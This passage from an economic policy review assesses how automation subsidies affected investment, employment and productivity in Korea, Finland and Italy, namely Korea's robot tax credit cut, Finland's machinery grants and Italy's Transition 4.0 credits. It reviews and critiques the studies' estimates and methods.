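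The 16.4 per cent rise in the minimum wage in January 2018 cannot explain the fall in robots, because it made workers more expensive and should have encouraged firms to automate. It may, however, have affected the comparison between large and small firms.

### Investment and jobs at the affected firms

To study individual firms, the researchers used company accounts from 2014 to 2021. They matched firms that lost part of the credit with small firms in the same industry that had similar assets, staff costs, investment and age, which left about 2,500 firms. They used difference-in-differences to compare how investment changed in the two groups. The accounts do not record robots, so the researchers measured all investment in fixed assets, including buildings and software.

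The study also splits the firms in half by an index of financial constraints based only on size and age. The index treats larger, older firms as able to borrow and smaller, younger ones as constrained. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Change at affected firms | All firms | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (points of total assets) | −2.8 (0.9) | +0.3 (0.8) | −5.5 (1.6) |
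| Employees | +2.0% (1.7) | +4.3% (2.2) | +1.9% (2.8) |
| Staff costs | −0.3% (1.6) | +1.3% (1.9) | −0.4% (2.9) |
| Sales | +1.1% (1.8) | +5.6% (2.6) | +1.3% (2.5) |

Investment fell by almost three percentage points of assets, and only financially constrained firms cut it. The drop is large, since firms in the sample invested 6 per cent of their assets in an average year. A firm with assets of 100 million that invested 6 million a year, all of it eligible, would lose 120,000 in credits. The estimate implies that it cut investment by 2.8 million, more than twenty times as much. The lost credits are far too small to explain this drop, which Braun attributes to constrained firms running short of cash. A few firms making very large investments may also account for much of the average, because the typical firm's fixed assets barely changed from year to year.

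The gap in investment was widest in 2018, narrowed in the next two years and widened again in 2021. That year Korea replaced the credit with one that paid small firms 10 per cent instead of 7, so some of the later gap may reflect small firms investing more.

On average, the reform had no detectable effect on employment. According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, affected firms increased employment, but this is true only of the unconstrained half. The estimates for unconstrained and constrained firms, 4.3 and 1.9 per cent, are well within each other's margin of error, so the data do not establish that the two groups behaved differently.

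Staff costs at the unconstrained firms rose by less than the number of staff, and Braun infers that the new workers were low-paid. The minimum wage could also explain this. If it raised pay most at the small firms in the comparison group, pay per worker at the affected firms would have fallen relative to theirs even if nobody's pay went down. Small firms might also have hired less, which would make the affected firms appear to have hired more. In July 2018, Korea cut the maximum working week from 68 hours to 52 at firms with 300 or more employees, which gave those firms a reason to hire more people for shorter hours, whether or not they used robots.

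### Did the credit cause overinvestment?

A tax credit can lead a firm to buy a machine that is not worth its full cost, because the state covers the difference. Economists call this overinvestment, since the same money would have earned more elsewhere. If the Korean credit caused overinvestment, cutting it should have improved how firms used their capital.

After the cut, sales at the unconstrained firms rose by 5.6 per cent relative to similar small firms, and operating profit rose by about 19 per cent. Constrained firms showed no clear gain in either. Holtmann and colleagues conclude that the unconstrained firms had bought too many robots and moved the money to better uses when the credit shrank.

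The profit gain is too large for this explanation. A 5 per cent credit takes only about 1,000 off the annual cost of a 100,000 machine, so that is the most a firm can waste on the machine each year and still gain from buying it. A firm with sales of 100 million and an operating profit of 5 million would need an extra 950,000 a year to raise that profit by 19 per cent. To get it, the firm would have to move about 95 million out of wasteful machines, which is nearly a whole year's sales. Firms could have bought robots that lost them money even with the credit, perhaps because automation was fashionable, but then the credit was not the main cause of the waste.

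There is also no direct evidence that the unconstrained firms bought fewer robots. Their total investment did not fall, and the accounts do not separate robots from other equipment. Sales per worker rose by only about 1 per cent because the firms also hired more workers. The study did not estimate total factor productivity because the reform changed both the machinery and the workforce used to calculate it.

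The study could not link the gains to investment. It used the reform as an instrumental variable for investment, which works only if the reform changed investment. The reform did not change investment among unconstrained firms, so the instrument was far too weak to use (F-statistic of 0.19). One result implies that more investment reduced operating profit by an impossible amount in the first year and raised it greatly in the second.

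The labels add to the uncertainty because the index uses only size and age, so "unconstrained" simply means bigger and older. A check that split firms by cash holdings gave similar results, but it used total cash, and big firms hold more. Large Korean firms may have done well after 2018 for reasons unrelated to borrowing or robots. The theory of overinvestment is sound, and Korea is a likely place to find it because it already has so many robots, but these estimates are only weak evidence that it happened.

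### Evidence from tax records

Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach studied the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024), using tax returns that show who claimed the credit. According to Braun's account of their study, about 5 per cent of small firms and almost 25 per cent of large ones claimed it. The credit was worth between 5.2 and 15 per cent of a claimant's tax bill, depending on the firm's size. Among manufacturers it was larger than all other investment credits combined.

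Kang, Lee and Quach also found that firms adopted fewer robots after the cut. At firms with annual revenue between 50 and 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8 per cent and earnings per worker fell. Their comparison relies mainly on the revenue limits that separated small firms from medium-sized ones, whereas Holtmann and colleagues' often depends on whether a firm belonged to a business group. Because the two comparisons differ, their shared finding of more jobs and lower average pay is more credible. But the change in working hours and the minimum wage could have affected both results, so the cause remains uncertain.

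Whether workers gained overall depends on how far average earnings fell and why. If a firm has 3.8 per cent more employees, its total wage bill shrinks when average earnings fall by more than about 3.7 per cent. Average earnings can also fall because a firm has hired junior staff, while existing workers earn as much as before. In that case, both new and existing workers may be better off. A full account of welfare, the question in the study's title, would also include the tax revenue the government saved and the profits firms lost.

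Other studies of Korean firms reach different conclusions about whether robots replace workers. Asia Economy's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* reports on a paper by Jeong Sora, a doctoral candidate at the University of Seoul, that found a small loss of jobs at firms that adopted robots. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that adopting robots raised employment, at first through temporary jobs, but did not raise labour productivity. Both studies compare firms that chose to adopt robots with firms that did not, so they are more vulnerable than the tax studies to bias from growing firms buying machines.

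### What Korea pays for now

In 2021 the integrated investment tax credit merged the automation credit with the other credits for equipment, so robots no longer have a credit of their own. For ordinary equipment, its basic rates started at 10 per cent for small firms, 3 per cent for medium-sized firms and 1 per cent for large ones. Medium-sized and large firms therefore stayed at the reduced rates of 2018, while small firms got more than before. Technologies that the government considers strategic receive higher rates.

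Korea also gives firms a tax credit for hiring. According to KPMG's *2025 Tax Reform*, a company can claim between 4 million and 15.5 million won (roughly $3,000 to $12,000) for each full-time employee it adds, for up to three years, and the 2025 reform extends the scheme to the end of 2028. By comparison, a large firm's 1 per cent investment credit on a $22,000 robot is $220. A firm that later cuts its workforce has to repay the hiring credit, so one that replaces workers with robots could lose far more than it gains from the investment credit.

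In 2024 the government launched a project that aims for 500 AI-run factories by 2030, according to the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. But in the same year Lee Jae Myung, then leader of the opposition and now president, proposed a levy on AI and robots to support people who lose their jobs. In *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, two ITIF staff opposed the levy and called for a 10 per cent investment credit for firms of every size. For a large firm buying an ordinary robot, that would be ten times the rate left by the 2018 cut. By early 2026 the debate had shifted to Hyundai Motor's plans for humanoid robots, and ITIF again warned that slower adoption would push production abroad.

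## Finland's machinery grants for small manufacturers

Finnish records show which machines a firm bought and why it wanted them, unlike Korean company accounts. To apply for a machinery grant, a firm had to describe its plan, and an official had to assess that plan in writing. Hirvonen and colleagues used these documents to study grants made between 1994 and 2018. Employment grew about 23 percentage points more at firms that won a grant than at rejected applicants, and few of the winners had set out to replace workers.

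### Who got the grants

The EU and the Finnish state usually each paid half of a grant. The EU's share came from its structural funds, which support development across the union, especially in remote regions. Regional offices called ELY Centres chose the recipients, mostly small and medium-sized manufacturers, and gave priority to small firms and remote areas. From 2014 to 2020, a small firm could get up to 35 per cent of a project's cost in the most favoured areas and nothing in the least favoured, according to *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022), an earlier version of the study. Firms could choose any technology as long as it was new.

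The average grant was about 80,000 euros, but the median was about 36,000. Firms had 17 workers on average and typically made metal parts, wood products or machinery. About 70 per cent of their staff were production workers, such as welders and machinists.

### Turning officials' reports into a chance of winning

The researchers compared 1,885 firms that won grants with 146 that applied but never won, and followed both groups from five years before the application to five years after. The winners had 18 workers on average, against 10 for the other firms, and had asked for 112,000 euros, against 47,000. Larger firms with more ambitious plans may grow faster even without a grant.

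To deal with this, the researchers adjusted for each firm's chance of winning, estimated from the officials' reports. Software turned each report into a list of numbers, so that reports with similar meanings had similar lists. A second program, trained on past decisions, used these lists to estimate each application's probability of winning. The estimates were accurate on average, so about 80 per cent of the applications given an 80 per cent chance did win.

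Two applications, each with a 94 per cent probability of winning a grant, show how this works. One official wrote that a flatbed laser would make the applicant more competitive, and another wrote that an engraving machine would speed up the other applicant's deliveries and improve quality. The firm buying the laser won a grant. The other was rejected because its machine was second-hand and of minor value. That is weak evidence about the firm's prospects, although a firm that buys second-hand may also have smaller plans.

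### More workers, but no more output from each

The table shows how winners changed relative to three comparison groups. Investment is the total for the application year and the next two years, and the other rows average the second to fifth years after the application. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Change at winning firms | Against losing applicants | Against losers, adjusted for chance of winning | Against similar firms that never applied |
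|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery investment (euros) | +103,800 (22,600) | +100,300 (29,300) | +124,500 (9,400) |
| Employment | +23.2% (6.1) | +23.4% (7.5) | +21.7% (1.8) |
| Revenue | +31.4% (7.8) | +33.3% (9.6) | +26.1% (2.3) |
| Revenue per worker | −0.5% (3.5) | −0.6% (4.3) | +1.2% (1.2) |
| Profit margin (points) | +0.1 (0.8) | −0.8 (1.0) | −0.7 (0.3) |
| Wages as a share of revenue (points) | −0.2 (0.5) | −0.1 (0.6) | −0.3 (0.2) |
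| Share of workers with a college degree (points) | +0.6 (0.9) | +0.6 (1.2) | +0.5 (0.3) |

TFP did not change either. The comparison with losing applicants is too imprecise to rule out a 6 per cent gain in revenue per worker, but the comparison with firms that never applied makes a gain above about 3.5 per cent unlikely. Average wages stayed the same, but the highest salary in each firm, which in firms this small is often the owner's, rose by 6 to 9 per cent in the 2022 version of the study.

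The 23 per cent figure is higher than the researchers' estimate that each 10,000 euros of grant added 0.25 jobs would imply. At that rate, one job per 40,000 euros, a firm that received 70,000 euros would add fewer than two workers, or about 10 per cent of an average firm's staff. The difference probably arises because the 23 per cent figure averages the firms' percentage changes, so a workshop that grows from four people to five counts as much as a firm that grows from 40 to 50.

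Each euro of grant led to one extra euro of machinery investment. If a grant covers a quarter of a project's cost, the firm spends four euros for each euro of grant, and would have spent roughly three of them anyway. Dividing the average rise in investment by the average grant gives a slightly higher figure, about 1.50 euros. Either way, the grants come close to the Italian evaluators' break-even point, where extra investment equals public cost.

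Over six years, winners' profits were about 96,000 euros higher than losers' after discounting at 5 per cent, and winners received about 70,000 euros in grants. The difference between the two sums is well within the margin of error. A grant by itself raises a firm's profit because the firm pays less for its machine, so these figures do not show that the extra investment earned much beyond the public money.

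### Expanding instead of automating

One of the firms the researchers visited makes pistons for industrial engines. It bought a computer-controlled machine tool, a robotic arm, a measuring device and design software. The robotic arm took over some tasks, but the chief executive said the aim was better pistons. "With the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons," he said. A piston is a small part of an engine's cost, but its failure can be very expensive, so customers care about quality. The firm also sells to narrow markets, where cutting prices would not bring in many more orders, so it grows by offering new products. Production workers learned to run the new machines, and the workforce's mix of formal qualifications barely changed.

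The scale effect in the first section worked through lower prices, but the piston maker grew by selling something different. To find out how common this was, the researchers read the applications of 1,805 firms and recorded every purpose each mentioned.

| Purpose mentioned in the application | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Expansion | 74% |
| Higher productivity or efficiency | 52% |
| New products | 31% |
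| Better quality | 30% |
| New capabilities or flexibility | 29% |
| Automating tasks, cutting labour costs or raising output per worker | 14% |

Only 4.7 per cent of firms gave a workforce motive without also planning to change their products. The program aimed partly to support employment, so applicants had a reason to play down job cuts. But 708 of the firms had also answered a confidential innovation survey unrelated to the grants, and only 21 per cent of them rated lower labour costs as highly important. Solutions for particular customers were rated highly important most often, by 43 per cent.

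How common new products appear to be among the projects depends on how researchers classify the applications. In 2022 Hirvonen and colleagues divided projects into those meant to produce something new and those meant to make the same output with new machines, and the first group was about ten times as large. Under the finer categories used in 2025, about 65 per cent of firms planned some change to their output, but fewer than half of those mentioned a new product, and many firms only wanted to make more.

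Winners' behavior after the grants fits their applications. They became four percentage points more likely to export, from a base of 28 per cent, introduced and dropped export products more often, and spent more on marketing. In a survey of manufacturers, winners' prices rose by about 31 per cent, whereas firms that automate to cut costs would be expected to lower theirs. That estimate comes from only 217 firms, and some of the rise probably reflects a switch to more expensive products.

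The type of production may explain why so few firms automated. One manufacturer could have automated its assembly work, but that would have committed it to particular models and parts, and it needed to update its products often. A robot line pays for itself over long runs of identical goods, which few of these firms made. Dongguan's factories made phone cases and bicycle helmets in large numbers, so robot lines suited them much better. In a later presentation, *What Do Technology Grants Do?*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025) suggest that new technology may affect flexible firms and mass producers differently. Their data cover only flexible firms, so they cannot test this.

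### The firms that meant to automate

The researchers also estimated effects separately by purpose, comparing each group with similar firms that had never applied. The top two groups in the table overlap because many firms mentioned both labour and productivity.

| Purpose in the application | Employment | Average years of education | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, with no change to products | +16.5% (6.8) | +0.22 (0.09) | +2.7% (5.7) |
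| Productivity, with no change to products | +14.3% (4.3) | +0.06 (0.05) | +4.5% (2.9) |
| All other applications | +23.4% (2.0) | +0.02 (0.02) | +0.8% (1.3) |

Even firms that set out to save labour took on more workers, though probably fewer than the rest. They also hired better-educated people, the only sign in the study that the grants shifted demand towards skill. But these firms include only about 70 grant winners, and the education result is just over twice its standard error. With several groups and outcomes to test, one such result could easily arise by chance.

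### Machinery and IT

The grants raised spending on machinery by about 104,000 euros and spending on software and other IT by only about 4,000. Hirvonen and colleagues think this may explain why the mix of skills did not change, since earlier studies that found rising demand for educated workers mostly looked at IT.

A wider comparison covers all Finnish manufacturers with more than two workers from 1999 to 2018, whether or not they had received a grant. Among firms of similar size in the same industry, those where the share of college graduates was ten percentage points higher spent about 560 euros more per worker on IT each year (the average was 1,016 euros). They spent only about 90 euros more per worker on machinery (the average was 5,322 euros), a difference that was not statistically significant. Across industries, differences in IT spending account for 59 per cent of the variation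 in how fast the share of graduates grew, while differences in machinery spending account for almost none.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, because firms with many engineers and office staff need more software. The correlations do not show that an IT grant would have led the same small manufacturers to hire graduates. Education is also a narrow measure of skill that leaves out what the piston maker's workers learned on the job.

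### How much rests on 146 firms

The main comparison is reliable only if the 146 losing applicants were comparable to the firms that won grants. The researchers read all the losers' files and found ten firms that had little chance of a grant because of weak finances or the owner's history. Leaving these out did not change the result. Losing applicants also grew slightly faster for a time than similar firms that had never applied, so they were not a group of failing businesses.

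Other checks weaken the estimate. When the researchers dropped the applications with the highest and lowest 20 per cent of predicted chances of winning a grant, the 2022 version gave an employment effect of 18.8 per cent with a standard error of 12.4, which is not statistically significant. About half the firms had applied more than once, and the study counts only the largest grant, so several grants may have helped some winners grow. Among firms that applied only once, the effect on jobs was roughly 16 per cent, about 30 per cent smaller than the main estimate. Those firms had asked for smaller grants, which may fully explain the difference.

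Where the grant was very small relative to the firm, employment grew no faster than at losing firms. This is some evidence against the possibility that winners were better firms that would have grown anyway. If they were, even those with tiny grants should have outgrown the losers. However, a firm that asks for a tiny grant may also have modest plans.

The researchers added three other designs, each with its own weakness. The comparison with firms that never applied, shown in the last column of the first table, pairs each winner with a firm of similar size, pay, recent growth and broad industry. This comparison is precise because so many firms never applied, but those firms may have had no plans to expand.

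A regression discontinuity design avoids that problem by comparing firms just below and just above a limit in the rules. In 2007 the balance-sheet limit for small firms rose from 5 million to 10 million euros, and small firms got priority and higher grant rates. Whether a firm fell just under or just over the new limit had little to do with its plans, especially since the researchers used balance sheets from 2004. In the 2022 version, the estimated effect on jobs was positive but only 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Firms close to the limit were also much bigger than the typical grant winner.

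The remaining design follows firms that made an unusually large purchase of machinery, whether or not they received a grant. In the 2022 version, employment rose by 16 per cent at firms with fewer than 25 workers and by 7 per cent at those with 25 to 75, while workers' education did not change. The pattern is therefore not limited to subsidised firms. But growing firms buy machines, as the French robot importers did, so this design cannot show that the machines caused the growth.

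Judging by these checks, the grants probably added jobs at the firms that won them. The size of the increase is less certain, because the design least affected by firms' own plans is also the least precise. The true increase could be well below 23 per cent.

The estimate also applies only to firms that were already close to investing. Firms that did not win a grant bought machines too. Managers said a grant matters most to a firm about to make a modest purchase, and less to firms with big plans or too little money to take part. Only 6 per cent of the surveyed firms named lack of credit as a major obstacle to innovation, and firms with more debt did not respond more strongly. A grant large enough to pay for a fully automated line might have had a different effect on jobs.

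### Grants in Britain and Hungary

The British grants also created jobs in small firms without raising total factor productivity. Officials awarded the British grants to create or protect jobs, whereas Finnish winners could hire as they liked. The Finnish result is therefore better evidence that small manufacturers wanted more workers to go with new machines. The British gains depended on continued support, since employment fell in places that lost their subsidies. Finnish winners were still larger than the comparison firms eight years after applying.

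Hirvonen and colleagues estimate that each job cost $44,000 in Finland, and cite $27,000 per job in Britain from the 2019 version of the British study. The British researchers' 2016 figure of about $2,500 covers only one year's spending. If a Finnish job lasts ten years, 40,000 euros comes to 4,000 euros per year of work, so much of the gap between such figures comes from how they are calculated.

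Balázs Muraközy and Álmos Telegdy (2023) also found that EU-funded grants to firms in Hungary had no effect on total factor productivity. Augusto Cerqua and Guido Pellegrini (2014) reached a similar conclusion about investment subsidies in Italy's poorer regions, where each job created cost about $68,000.

If grants make firms bigger but no more efficient, their value depends largely on what the new workers would otherwise have done. In Finland, 46 per cent of the people hired by firms that won grants had not been working, though many came straight from education and might soon have found another job. Only 14 per cent of all hires had been unemployed. Those who came from other firms had typically left larger ones, with revenue of about 184,000 euros per worker, compared with 147,000 at the firms that hired them. Revenue per worker varies between industries for many reasons, but the grants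 may have drawn some people away from more productive employers.

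## Italy's tax breaks for digitally connected machines

From 2017 Italy gave a tax break to any firm that bought a machine on an official list, which included robots, machine tools and automated warehouses, and connected it to the firm's own computer systems. Officials did not choose which firms to support, as they did in Finland. Firms that claimed the tax break invested more than other firms, and the smaller ones hired more people, but there was almost no gain in total factor productivity. Since nearly every buyer could claim the tax break, evaluators struggled to find similar firms that had not claimed it, and their estimates of extra investment are probably too high.

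### From extra deductions to tax credits

In 2017 and 2018, hyper-depreciation let firms deduct 250 per cent of a machine's cost, which saved 36,000 euros more in tax on a 100,000-euro machine than ordinary depreciation did. In 2019 the government raised the deduction to 270 per cent for the first 2.5 million euros and cut it for the largest investments (Romano 2020, *Crescono gli occupati grazie agli investimenti agevolati in tecnologie 4.0*). In 2020 a tax credit replaced hyper-depreciation under a program called Transition 4.0. Firms received the credit in five yearly instalments at first and in three from 2021.

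The table gives the tax relief as a share of the price. The last column gives the relief's present value for a 100,000-euro machine in the lowest band, using Braun's assumptions of a 5 per cent discount rate and ten-year depreciation.

| Year | First €2.5 million | €2.5 to 10 million | €10 to 20 million | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 (deduction) | 36% | 36% | 36% | 29,200 |
| 2019 (deduction) | 40.8% | 36% | 12% | 33,100 |
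| 2020 (credit) | 40% | 20% | none | 36,400 |
| 2021 (credit) | 50% | 30% | 10% | 47,700 |
| 2022 (credit) | 40% | 20% | 10% | 38,100 |
| 2023–2025 (credit) | 20% | 10% | 5% | 19,100 |

The tax relief was highest in 2021 and fell by 60 per cent within two years. In 2025 the government also capped total relief at 2.2 billion euros, so firms could no longer count on receiving it.

Firms in southern Italy could add a regional credit, the Bonus Sud, which paid small firms 45 per cent of the price. In 2021 a small southern firm could therefore get back 95 per cent of what it spent. A 100,000-euro machine would eventually cost it 5,000 euros, so buying it could make sense for the firm even if the machine earned little more than that over its lifetime.

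### Hiring after hyper-depreciation

Bratta, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Digitalization Policies*, studied the first year of hyper-depreciation. They worked at the finance ministry and at Confindustria, Italy's main employers' federation, both of which had an interest in the result. The government had expected the measure to cover 10 billion euros of investment in 2017, but companies' tax returns showed only 3.8 billion. Buyers of machine tools waited 6.6 months on average for delivery, and 46 per cent of the year's orders probably arrived too late to count. Including these orders, the researchers estimated the total at about 7 billion, or 8.5 per cent of what Italian firms normally spent on machinery in a year.

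Romano argues that much of this investment would not have happened without the tax breaks, because 84.7 per cent of the firms that claimed them had not invested in such technology before. This is weak evidence, because the measure counts a firm as an earlier investor only if it had adopted at least two of the new technologies, and by the same measure about 91 per cent of all firms had not invested either. If anything, the firms that claimed were slightly more advanced than the rest.

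To estimate the effect on jobs, the researchers matched these firms with others that had looked similar in 2016 and compared the changes in employment using difference-in-differences. By March 2019 employment had grown by 11.3 per cent at firms that claimed the tax breaks and by 4.4 per cent at the others, a gap of about 7 percentage points. The gap came from extra hiring, since workers left both groups at about the same rate. Compared with similar firms, hiring rose most at large firms, by 10.9 points, and by 1.6 points at the smallest. Skilled manual workers and machine operators got more of the new jobs than professionals did, except at large firms.

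This estimate measures what happened at firms that bought machines, but the tax break may not have caused the purchases. As with the French robot importers, growing demand may explain both the purchases and the hiring. Hiring was already higher in 2017, when many of the machines had only just arrived, which is consistent with this explanation. On the other hand, some of the comparison firms may have ordered machines in 2017 and received them a year later, which would make the estimate too low.

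### Who claimed the Transition 4.0 credit

Between 2020 and 2023, firms earned 35 billion euros in Transition 4.0 credits. About 27 billion was for machines, and most of the rest was for research and staff training. A committee from the Bank of Italy and the Ministry of Economy and Finance, with members from the industry ministry, evaluated the machine credit in May 2026. It studied companies for which it had both tax returns and accounts. These companies had spent 60.2 billion euros on eligible machines and earned 21.8 billion in credits.

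About 30 per cent of large firms claimed the credit, but only 2 per cent of micro-enterprises, the smallest class by revenue, did. The committee used synthetic difference-in-differences, comparing claimants with firms that had not claimed, weighted to match the claimants' earlier investment. It did this separately for each firm size and year of first claim.

The committee left out firms that had already used hyper-depreciation, because it wanted to measure the effect of a first purchase. The remaining firms made up about three-quarters of those that claimed but had earned only 47 per cent of the credits. Less than half the money is therefore behind the main estimates:

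| Firm size | Investment before the program (share of assets) | Estimated rise in investment (points of assets) | Estimated rise in employment growth (points) | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 5.2% | 3.5 to 4.0 | 3 to 5 | No clear gain |
| Small | 4.4% | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2 to 3 | +2.2%, only for firms that first claimed in 2020 |
| Medium | 3.9% | 0.7 | About 2 | No clear gain |
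| Large | 3.4% | 0.4 | No clear change | No clear gain |

Among small and medium-sized firms, the job gains were clear for only two of the four yearly groups. Large firms added no jobs, although they had raised their hiring most under hyper-depreciation. This may be because the committee excluded the large firms that had used hyper-depreciation, leaving those that had been slower to invest.

### Comparing buyers with firms that did not buy

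Any firm that bought an eligible machine had good reason to claim the credit, so the committee was largely comparing firms that bought machines with firms that did not. This comparison makes the credit look more effective than it was.

Suppose 100 similar firms each replace a 100,000-euro machine every ten years, and the credit has no effect on them. The ten firms due to buy in 2021 claim the credit, and each invests 100,000 euros while the other 90 invest nothing. An evaluator comparing the two groups would attribute the whole difference to the credit. Matching the firms on their earlier investment does not help, because buyers and non-buyers looked the same until the purchase.

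The committee acknowledges that firms selected themselves into the program, and it worried most about those whose productivity rose unexpectedly. It adjusted for each firm's recent productivity, age and size, and for yearly changes in its industry. The estimate for micro-enterprises barely changed. But these adjustments don't account for firms that were already due to replace a machine.

Changes in the credit rate allow a rough check on how much of the estimated effect is a response to the credit. Micro-enterprises that first claimed in 2020 invested 5.6 points more than the comparison firms that year. Those that first claimed in 2023, when the credit was worth about half as much, invested 4.0 points more. If each euro of credit had the same effect in both years, about 2.2 of the 5.6 points would have appeared without any credit. This calculation uses only two years, one of them the first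 year of the pandemic, but it suggests that a large part of the estimate is not a response to the credit.

Some evidence suggests that the tax breaks did more than bring purchases forward. Micro-enterprises that first claimed in 2020 were still investing 2.9 points more than the comparison firms in 2023. If they had only made planned purchases earlier, their investment should have dropped below that of the comparison firms. But firms that were growing for unrelated reasons would also have kept investing.

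The pandemic makes the effect even harder to isolate. Firms earned 9.6 billion euros of the credits in 2021, when the rate was highest and the economy was recovering. Adjusting for each industry's ups and downs removes any rebound the whole industry shared, but within an industry, the firms that recovered fastest were also the most likely to buy machines. The committee found similar results whichever year firms first claimed the credit, and concludes that neither the pandemic nor the energy crisis affected its estimates. But the credit rate fell from 50 to 20 per cent over the same period, so the similar results are also a reason to doubt that the credit was the main cause.

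### How much investment the credits produced

The committee sums up the program in four ratios, which do not all have the same denominator.

| Result | What the committee counted | What it divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 22% | Extra investment | All investment in tangible assets by the firms that claimed, 2020–2023 |
| 1.5 to 2 euros | Extra investment | The cost of the credits |
| 109,000 to 270,000 euros | The cost of the credits | Extra jobs at the firms that claimed |
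| 4 to 8% | Extra income tax on wages, up to 2023 | The cost of the credits |

The 13 to 22 per cent is a share of what these firms spent on all tangible assets, including buildings and machines that did not qualify. The 22 per cent comes from the firms in the main estimates. To get the 13 per cent, the committee assumed that firms that had already used hyper-depreciation responded as strongly as the rest. The committee's Italian summary, *Piano Transizione 4.0* (Banca d'Italia and Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze, 2026), puts extra investment at 27 to 43 per cent of the total at micro-enterprises and 10 to 15 per cent at large firms.

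If each euro of credit led to 1.50 euros of extra investment, the 21.8 billion euros of credits produced about 33 billion in total. Firms spent 60 billion on subsidised machines, so they would have bought nearly half of them anyway. If each euro of credit led to 2 euros of extra investment, they would have bought a little over a quarter anyway. If these estimates are right, the state paid between 50 and 67 cents for each extra euro invested, well below the break-even point of one euro.

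The result for large firms gives reason for doubt. The committee estimates that each euro of credit led the large firms in its main sample to invest 4.60 euros more. Large firms spent only about 3.20 euros on eligible machines for each euro of credit, so the credit would have to have caused all of that spending and a further 1.40 euros of spending on other things. The committee suggests that firms put up new buildings and bought other equipment to go with the machines. Some firms may have done so, but the estimate is also very sensitive to small errors. Large firms have so many assets that if half of the 0.4-point rise had another cause, the figure would fall to 2.30 euros.

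The committee also seems to have left out part of the public cost. Firms that claimed the machine credit earned another 5 billion euros from the Bonus Sud, which paid for some of the same equipment. Some of these firms would have received that money without Transition 4.0. Including the whole sum would lower the yield from 1.50–2 euros to 1.20–1.60 euros.

One step in the committee's calculation, however, would make the extra investment look smaller than it was. The committee measured investment as a share of a firm's total assets but, by its own description, multiplied the result by tangible assets alone, which are smaller because they exclude cash and stock.

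### Jobs and their cost

The committee estimates that the credit raised employment at the firms that claimed it by 0.7 to 3.4 per cent of their workforce before the program. The range is wide partly because the committee could not estimate an effect for some groups of firms. The low figure assumes that the credit created no jobs in those groups, and the high one assumes the average effect for firms of their size. The range also depends on whether the calculation includes firms that had used hyper-depreciation.

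The committee's estimate of 109,000 to 270,000 euros per job is hard to reconcile with these percentages. The firms whose size it reports for 2019 had about 3.5 million workers, and 0.7 to 3.4 per cent of that is 24,000 to 117,000 jobs. Dividing 21.8 billion euros by those numbers gives 185,000 to 900,000 euros per job. The true cost is probably lower, because the 2019 figures omit some of the firms. The committee does not publish the number of jobs it used, but its lowest estimate looks optimistic.

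The committee considers its range normal for such programs. It cites a study by Cingano and colleagues of an older Italian program of investment grants for disadvantaged areas, which cost about 248,000 euros per job at 2023 prices. None of these figures includes jobs that other firms lost or gained.

New workers also pay income tax, and the committee estimates that this returned 4 to 8 euros to the state for every 100 euros of credits. It applied the usual income tax rate to the average wage in each group of firms. The estimate stops in 2023 and leaves out social security contributions, so the state may recover more in the end. But it also counts all the tax on each new job, as if nobody had moved from another taxed job. In Finland, only 46 per cent of the people hired by grant winners had not been working. If the same was true in Italy, the state recovered only about 2 to 4 euros for every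 100 euros of credits. The committee found no clear increase in taxable company profits.

### Why productivity did not rise

Machinery per worker rose by roughly 19 to 31 per cent at micro-enterprises. With the typical weight of 0.3 for machinery, that alone should raise output per worker by about 6 to 9 per cent. The committee found gains in revenue per worker of about 7 per cent for micro-enterprises that first claimed in 2020 and 4 per cent for those that first claimed in 2021. Extra machinery can therefore explain the whole increase, even if firms did not use their machinery any better.

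The committee considered whether the gains might come later, since firms often need years to reorganise around new technology and productivity can dip before it rises. The committee's data end in 2023, so they follow the earliest group for four years and the last for only one. But the committee is cautious about this explanation because it has no evidence that gains will come.

It puts more weight on the lack of other investment, arguing that machines seldom raise productivity unless firms also invest in skills, organisation and research. It says Italian firms used the credits almost entirely for equipment. Giunta and Mantuano (2025), in *Digital transition*, also blame a shortage of advanced skills and suitable ways of organising work, and add that frequent changes to the incentives made them less effective.

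But the committee's own tests do not support its explanation. It looked separately at firms with more skilled workers and firms that had made other digital investments, and neither group became more productive. The tests could have missed small gains, and a firm with skilled workers can still be badly organised, so a shortage of skills remains a possible but unproven explanation.

### Paying for training as well

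Italy also tried to address the shortage of skills directly, with a separate tax credit for training in digital technologies. It covered 70 per cent of eligible spending for small firms, 50 per cent for medium-sized firms and 30 per cent for large ones. Firms earned 2.6 billion euros in training credits between 2020 and 2022, but only 38 per cent of that went to firms that had also claimed the machine credit.

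*The effects of Italy's Industry 4.0 adoption and training program* (Caloffi, Gastaldi and colleagues, 2024) compared 18,630 manufacturers that used only the investment incentive from 2017 with 1,963 that also used the training credit. It matched both groups with manufacturers that had used neither and had similar employment, value added and wages from 2012 to 2016. The firms that only invested added jobs and raised their value added per worker. Those that also trained their staff added jobs but did not become more productive, and for a time their value added and wages were lower than they would have been without the training.

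Training may have reduced these firms' output at first because it took employees away from their usual work. The firms that trained were also larger, averaging 70 employees compared with 53, and more of them had taken on big projects. They may have chosen training because they faced a harder change, in which case the comparison makes training look worse than it was. The data end in 2021, so they would miss benefits that appeared later. Even so, nothing in the study suggests that adding a training credit would have made the investment program raise productivity.

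### Subsidised loans for smaller firms

Since 2014 the Nuova Sabatini scheme has helped small and medium-sized firms borrow to buy equipment. The state contributes towards the interest on their bank loans. From 2017 the contribution equalled interest at 2.75 per cent a year for ordinary machines and 3.575 per cent for digital ones. On a 100,000-euro loan repaid in five equal yearly instalments, that comes to about 8,250 and 10,700 euros, so a firm received only about 2,500 euros more for choosing a digital machine.

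Ughi and Mina (2023), in *Digital Advantage*, studied firms that received the tax breaks in 2017 and followed them until 2019. The results differed greatly between the two comparison groups they used.

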